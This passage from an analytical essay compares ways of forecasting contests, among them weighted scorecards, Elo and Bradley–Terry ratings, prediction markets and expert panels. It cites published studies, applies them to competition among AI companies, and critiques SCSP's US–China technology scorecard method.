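where a higher θ means a stronger pull. Ridge regression, the standard method, pulls the weights towards zero instead, which amounts to assuming that no factor matters. It did well overall but got worse when the pull was strong. The version that pulled towards equal weights stayed accurate at every strength, and so did one that pulled towards take-the-best. A pull towards a scrambled set of weights did not work, so the benefit came from having a sensible starting point.

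*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports that a simple average of forecasts often beats more complicated weighting, partly because the possible gains from better weights are too small to offset the error in estimating them. Csurilla and Csató also found no significant gain from estimating the weights when they combined their two forecasts. But both were forecasts of the same match, so the result doesn't justify averaging compute with talent.

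Finally, the analyst should publish the factors, weights, scaling and data sources in advance, because weights chosen afterwards can easily fit past results by luck.

### Ratings that learn from results

If the same rivals meet repeatedly, their results may be a better guide than their inputs. The Bradley–Terry model gives each rival a rating θ and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

This is Hirshleifer's contest success function with k equal to 1. It also matches Tullock's formula, with an exponent of 1, if each rating is the natural logarithm of the rival's strength. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, update θ after every game:

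new rating = old rating + η × (result − predicted probability)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and η sets how quickly the ratings change.

A scorecard can supply the starting ratings. If the inputs multiply, A is 1.68 times as strong as B, so A's rating is 0.52 higher and its chance of winning is 63%. If B wins the first contest and η is 0.1, A loses 0.063 points, B gains the same amount, and A's chance in the next contest falls to 60%. After enough contests, the ratings depend mostly on results, so an error in the scorecard's original weights matters little.

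Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and people's votes between AI chatbots, and rejected it for all eight. Elo still often predicted better than more complex methods. In Renju, a board game for which the data had about 50 games per player, Elo's average error, measured by log loss, was 0.604, against 0.669 for a method that tracked each pair of players separately and 0.693 for a coin toss. The more complex methods beat Elo in the card game Hearthstone, where the data had more than 4,600 games for each of 27 players. A simple rating is therefore the safer choice when results are scarce.

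Results can also become outdated. A football club's Elo rating at the start of a season doesn't reflect the players it has just bought. Csurilla and Csató compared Elo with the estimated market value of each club's squad, a measure of inputs, and found the two almost equally accurate. Averaging the two forecasts was significantly better than Elo alone, but not significantly better than market values alone. They also cite a 2018 study by Peeters, in which market values predicted matches between national teams better than two rankings based on results. National teams play fewer games than clubs, which may be why their results were less informative.

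This is good evidence that inputs can predict contests. But squad value differs from a typical scorecard because it measures every player in money. The estimates reflect what people think clubs would pay for each player, so no analyst has to decide how to weight goalkeepers against strikers. Compute, talent and data also have prices, but a dollar spent on chips may not improve an AI system as much as a dollar spent on researchers, or vice versa.

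### Markets and panels

Prediction markets and panels can forecast contests that happen only once. A market contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and trades at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, scored daily forecasts of the 2024 US presidential election. Four markets without a tight limit on bets had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, while three models based on polls had scores between 0.241 and 0.252. PredictIt, which limited each trader to 850 dollars per contract, scored 0.219. Kalshi's traders were 86% male and half were under 30. But traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and the side they took was unrelated to the politics of their home areas.

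The daily scores for the presidential race all depend on one result, so they provide less evidence for the comparison than they appear to. The markets gave Trump a higher chance than the models did throughout the autumn, so they were bound to score better once he won. In 24 House districts where Kalshi opened contracts six days before the election and attracted less than $250,000 in total, the polling site FiveThirtyEight scored better than Kalshi, 0.192 to 0.241 (lower is better).

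Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites Clinton and Huang's analysis of more than 2,500 markets from the 2024 elections. Polymarket, the biggest platform, was right 67% of the time and Kalshi 78%. PredictIt did better than both, despite its limits on bets. This conflicts with Crane and Strumpf's ranking of the platforms, perhaps because the two studies covered different contests and scored them differently. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which used 353 million trades, found that how closely prices match outcomes depends on the subject, the time left and the amount of trading. A 60-cent price on a thinly traded AI contract may therefore not mean a 60% chance.

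A panel can forecast as accurately as a market, depending on how the organiser combines its answers. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* describes an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to trade on geopolitical events or to state their probabilities. Over 261 events, market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But in Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, Pavel Atanasov, one of the researchers, said that forecasters working in teams were the most accurate once statistical algorithms had combined their answers. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade and state probabilities, and emphasised the "surprising informational value" of just asking.

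In late August, Anthropic's model was in first place on LiveBench and its Kalshi contract was trading near 60 cents, which implies about a 60% chance of winning. A panel of eight experts gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 36.7% and companies without a contract 9.5%. If Anthropic wins, the Brier score for its chances, where lower is better, will be 0.16 for the market and 0.42 for the panel. If Anthropic loses, it will be 0.36 for the market and 0.12 for the panel. One result won't show which method is better, but both forecasts are on record, so anyone can score them.

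### The SCSP Tech Scorecard

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that studies technology competition with China, published a new scorecard method in 2026. It compares the United States and China in one technology at a time, on five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and "national leverage", which covers government policy and alliances. Analysts choose metrics for each category, rate each metric's importance as high, medium or low, and score both countries from 1 to 5. They calculate a weighted average for each category and judge which way each metric is moving.

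SCSP gives less weight to metrics that duplicate others, which limits double counting. It also does not add the five categories into one total, because that would "make assumptions about the importance of each category". But experts then look at the five results and name an overall leader, which still requires weighing the categories. Because they do this in their heads, nobody can vary the weights or test them.

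Within a category, the method averages 1-to-5 grades, so it has the problems that come from treating grades as quantities. The choice of weights can also change which country leads. Suppose a category has two metrics, one of high importance and one of low importance. The United States scores 5 on the first and 2 on the second, and China scores 4 on both. If "high" counts three times as much as "low", the United States leads by 4.25 to 4. If it counts one and a half times as much, China leads by 4 to 3.8.

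SCSP also gives a metric less weight if its data are old or incomplete. This confuses how much a factor matters with how well anyone has measured it. If a vital factor has poor data, its weight should stay high and the forecast should have a wider range.

The method omits most of the later steps. It has no probabilities, no baselines, no score against results and no share for third countries, although one could lead in some of these technologies. Its labels come closest to a forecast. SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology* defines "US lead" to mean that China would need major structural changes or unexpected breakthroughs to close the gap within five years. An analyst could score that label if SCSP defined the gap and gave a probability, but the "China lead" label has no time limit.

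By late November 2026, SCSP had published scorecards on robotics, autonomous vehicles, quantum technology, biotechnology and small modular reactors, but not on AI. Its *State of Competition* (2026) gives the United States a "slight overall lead" in quantum technology, which isn't one of the method's three labels and could mean almost any probability above a half. For small modular reactors, it puts the United States ahead on innovation and China ahead on the capacity to build and deploy them. That finding would be easy to turn into a question with a date, such as whether China will have more of these reactors in commercial operation than the United States at the end of 2030.

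SCSP could also score its earlier judgements against later events. In 2022, it assessed 12 technologies that it expected to drive the competition between 2025 and 2030, and it updated the assessment in 2025. The results would show how much confidence the new scorecards deserve.

### What scorecards are still good for

SCSP presents its scorecard mainly as a diagnosis, and the method suits that purpose better than forecasting. The reactor scorecard shows that the United States is weak at building and deploying reactors, and the government can act on that without knowing who will win.

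A scorecard also makes disagreements easier to settle. Suppose one analyst expects A to win and another expects B. If they fill in the same table, they may find that they agree on every figure and disagree only about whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute. They can then look for evidence on that question.
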